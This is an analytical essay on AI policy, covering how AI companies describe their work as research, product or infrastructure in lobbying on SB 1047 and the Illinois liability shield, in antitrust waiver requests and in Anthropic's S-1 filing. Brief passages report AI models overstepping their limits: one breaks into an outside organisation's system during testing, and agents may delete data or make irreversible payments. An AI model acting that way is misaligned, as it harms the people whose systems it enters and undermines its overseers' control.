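Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the research argument most plainly when he told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive. He became one of the best-known critics of California's SB 1047. Business letters about the bill mostly made other arguments. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm, wrote on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken American leadership. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher whose start-up had raised $230 million, wrote that the bill would harm American innovation, according to Fortune (2024).

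OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August to its author, state senator Scott Wiener. OpenAI introduced itself as "founded in 2015 as a research laboratory" and described ChatGPT as one of the tools it had since released to the public, but it did not ask for research to be exempt. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security and states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts. It said states could instead write targeted rules on problems such as deepfakes, and "help build essential AI infrastructure, such as data centers and power plants".

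All three descriptions therefore appear in one short letter to a legislator. The research description refers to the company's origins, the product description to the tools it sells, and the infrastructure description to the buildings it needs. OpenAI also compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which it said the federal government primarily regulates. The telephone is an awkward precedent for a company that wants light regulation, because American telephone companies were public utilities for most of the twentieth century and state commissions set many of the local rates.

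The bill's supporters responded by pointing to the potential dangers of large models. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to shut down the electric grid and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether large models would make this easier. He also said that OpenAI's letter did not criticise any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), former employees who had joined the company to work on safety warned of unprecedented cyberattacks and help with biological weapons.

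Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's AI bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic had first asked for changes. After legislators made some of them, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it chose models by size (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, while the bill would apply strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted the law to consider whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied that it mainly required developers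 to have, disclose and follow a safety policy.

Governor Newsom's reasoning supports regulating uses and gives no special protection to research. A law based on it would not have covered OpenAI's prototype, which was not serving customers when it broke into Hugging Face. But Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed SB 53.

### State laws and a liability shield

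After 2024 the companies argued with legislators mainly about which government should regulate them. In its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed protecting companies from state AI laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. In August it suggested that California treat developers as complying with state law if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September, three weeks before Newsom signed it, but said it would prefer a federal law. Meta funded a California political committee to support candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation.

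In April 2026 OpenAI backed Illinois SB 3444, a bill to limit AI developers' liability that Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham had introduced on 4 February. PPC Land describes this as a notable shift for a company that had until then mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. Critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, and at least $1 billion in property damage.

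Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer could satisfy the publication requirement by accepting the EU's safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to the official synopsis. OpenAI had suggested nearly the same alternative to California eight months earlier. The Illinois law would lapse if Congress or a federal agency imposed overlapping requirements.

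Suppose an attacker uses Larch to make a nerve agent, and Dunmore tested the model carelessly but did not knowingly ignore a serious risk. If the attack badly injures 60 people, they can sue Dunmore for negligence. If it badly injures 160 and Dunmore has published its documents, none of them can recover anything from Dunmore. The Illinois shield protects the company only when the harm is greatest, which is also when the company could least afford to pay. Unlike the cap on nuclear operators' liability, it came with no fund for victims.

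An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people have the technology, according to Fortune (2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants strict liability for frontier developers, told Fortune that the approach was "pretty indefensible" because it offered almost total protection in return for very little. His objection is hard to answer because California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so the companies that stood to gain most from the bill's protection would have had to do little more to get it. SB 315, the law that Illinois did pass, does not change victims' existing rights.

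OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is the best evidence that a company sought to reduce its liability through legislation, but it does not involve labeling AI as research, product, or infrastructure. The bill would have protected OpenAI whether a court called ChatGPT a product or a service.

### Requests for power, land and finance

AI companies call their work infrastructure when they ask for public support. In March 2025 submissions to the White House, Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, and Google asked for easier permitting and more transmission lines. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI wrote to the White House science office asking the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and parts of the electricity grid. It also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid equipment.

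The following week OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the financing for chips. After a public outcry, Friar said OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. The episode suggests that OpenAI saw a political limit to the infrastructure argument, since taxpayers can accept faster permits more easily than the risk of a private company failing.

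None of this contradicts the claim that ChatGPT is a service. A telephone company provides a service over infrastructure, and it can ask for land for its masts and still call itself a service provider. The companies' requests concerned buildings and electricity, which are infrastructure in the ordinary sense. Dunmore would contradict itself if it told a county that it needed priority for power because hospitals cannot work without Larch, then told a hospital that it could withdraw Larch on a week's notice.

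### The antitrust waiver

The companies' 2026 request for an antitrust exemption fits the charge least well. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding, saying that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court held that it could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

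That precedent made it legally risky for companies to agree on the slowdown that Dario Amodei called for in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Both statements soon appeared in a lawsuit by four consumers, who relied on the companies' public statements to accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged harm was to paying subscribers.

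The companies also took the matter to Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they sought a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, which the administration described as an attempt to keep rivals out. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would create only a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.

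The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown would save the participants money whatever their motive. Suppose Dunmore and three rivals each spend $10 billion a year on training, mainly to stop customers from leaving for a better model. If all four agree to halve that, each saves $5 billion and loses few customers, because none has pulled ahead. The public might still gain if the slower pace prevented a disaster, but antitrust judges are poorly placed to estimate that benefit.

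The research label would have helped the companies only a little here. A 1984 law eased antitrust rules for joint research ventures. Courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and members that notify the government face only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Dunmore and its rivals could use this law to develop shared tests for dangerous abilities, but it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, as a slowdown would.

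Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need a new antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) and offered them two answers, one of which was that no exemption is needed. The case for an exemption is weakest for shared testing and strongest for an agreement to delay new models. Even for such an agreement, a statute that set the pace for every company would be better, since companies obeying a law are not conspiring with one another. Amodei asks for such a statute in his November plan.

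By asking for a waiver, the companies accepted that they were commercial rivals whose decisions affect paying customers, and that development itself can be dangerous enough to need slowing. Neither admission would help a company argue that legislators should leave its research alone.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company has less freedom in what it tells investors than in what it tells legislators. If the registration statement for a share offering misstates or omits something important, the company is strictly liable to people who bought the shares, so it has a reason to list every risk its lawyers can identify.

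Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. The first page gives the company's industry code as 7372, which the Securities and Exchange Commission labels "Services-Prepackaged Software". The label combines both sides of the argument in *Garcia*, but has no effect on liability. The company describes its public purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", which includes research and operation without favouring either.

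Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's IPO filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX's risk factors filled 38 pages. Anthropic told investors that it could face claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and breach of consumer protection law. It said that whether AI systems are products or services remains an open question, and that the answer could affect the extent of its liability (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). It also disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents on consumer protection, privacy and product safety in October.

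Agents make the question harder. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) described a draft of the prospectus, in which Anthropic warned of legal claims over agents that have deep access to customers' systems and run for days at a time. Such an agent might delete a customer's data or make a payment that nobody can reverse. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic thought it was unsettled whether an agent's actions are a product, a service or something else, and whether they can legally bind the person who deployed the agent. The company also warned that the liability limits in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate". For Dunmore, this would mean that even a careful contract with the hospital might not settle in advance how much a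 mistake would cost.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A similar shortage of insurance led to the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for nuclear accidents. Anthropic's warning could therefore become an argument for capping AI liability, though Nolan doesn't suggest that the company used it that way.

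Anthropic told investors that four of its models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. Almazora reports that one model found a stored password, took administrator control of an outside organisation's system and viewed a person's data. Anthropic suspended some of its pre-release cybersecurity tests as a result. It also said that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that misbehaviour inside the company could introduce flaws into future models.

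Readers disagreed about how frank these disclosures were. Nolan thought they were perhaps the wildest any company had made before going public, and quoted the warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that, to sound like a normal business, the company had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The two views are compatible, since a company can disclose an alarming risk and still give it little space in a 335-page filing.

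Much of the difference between Anthropic's caution and OpenAI's argument in the Florida cases that ChatGPT cannot be a product comes from the audience, though Anthropic may look more candid. A defendant's lawyer is supposed to argue for the interpretation that helps the client, while a securities lawyer is supposed to list every interpretation that could hurt. Anthropic's lawyers could therefore call Claude a service in a future lawsuit without contradicting the prospectus.

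### Labels, interests and motives

The charge is partly right. Defendants have called chatbots services, and companies seeking power and tax credits have called their projects infrastructure. The claim about research is weaker. LeCun argued against regulating research and development, but the main corporate objections to SB 1047 concerned innovation, investment and federal authority. It is also not clear that the companies have given incompatible labels to the same activity. It can be accurate to say that OpenAI began as a laboratory, that ChatGPT is a service and that a data centre is infrastructure, just as Larch was an experiment before Dunmore sold it.

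Companies' positions on particular obligations reveal more than the labels they use. OpenAI preferred federal regulation to SB 1047 in 2024, sought a way around state duties in 2025, and in 2026 supported a liability shield and proposed a testing system in which the evaluator could not block a release. Each of these would have left OpenAI with fewer binding duties than the alternative under discussion. OpenAI may also have believed that each was good policy. A national rule, for example, is simpler than fifty state rules.

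Anthropic, by contrast, has supported regulation several times. It gave SB 1047 cautious support, endorsed SB 53, and asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. Supporting a rule is better evidence of conviction when the rule would hurt the supporter. Endorsing SB 53 is therefore weak evidence, because Anthropic already published a safety policy and the law mostly required it to continue. Asking for a government power to block releases is stronger evidence, since the first model blocked could be Anthropic's own. Proposing a waiting period, as Amodei's November plan does, is also stronger evidence, since it would set back the leading developer most.

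Even these positions have a commercial side, since strict rules can deter newcomers and a company that expects regulation may prefer to help write it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also told investors that it would accept resident evaluators unilaterally but that the rest of its pacing plan depended on the whole industry. A developer that slowed down alone might lose customers to its rivals without making anyone much safer. This explanation is at least as plausible as the cynical one, that the company wants credit for a sacrifice it does not intend to make.

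Anthropic delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft. The delay was costly, and Anthropic warned investors that further pauses could reduce its revenue and let competitors pull ahead. But this too is limited evidence of its motives, because a company that cared nothing about public safety might have done the same to protect its most valuable property. The White House Accord is even weaker evidence, because six companies with very different records signed it together.

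Public statements can show what a company asked for, when it asked and whether it would have benefited, but not whether it believed its reasons. Internal documents would be better evidence, such as a memo in which managers chose the word "service" after their lawyers had estimated what the alternative would cost, or one in which engineers called the same system a product among themselves. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI in San Francisco may eventually obtain such documents.
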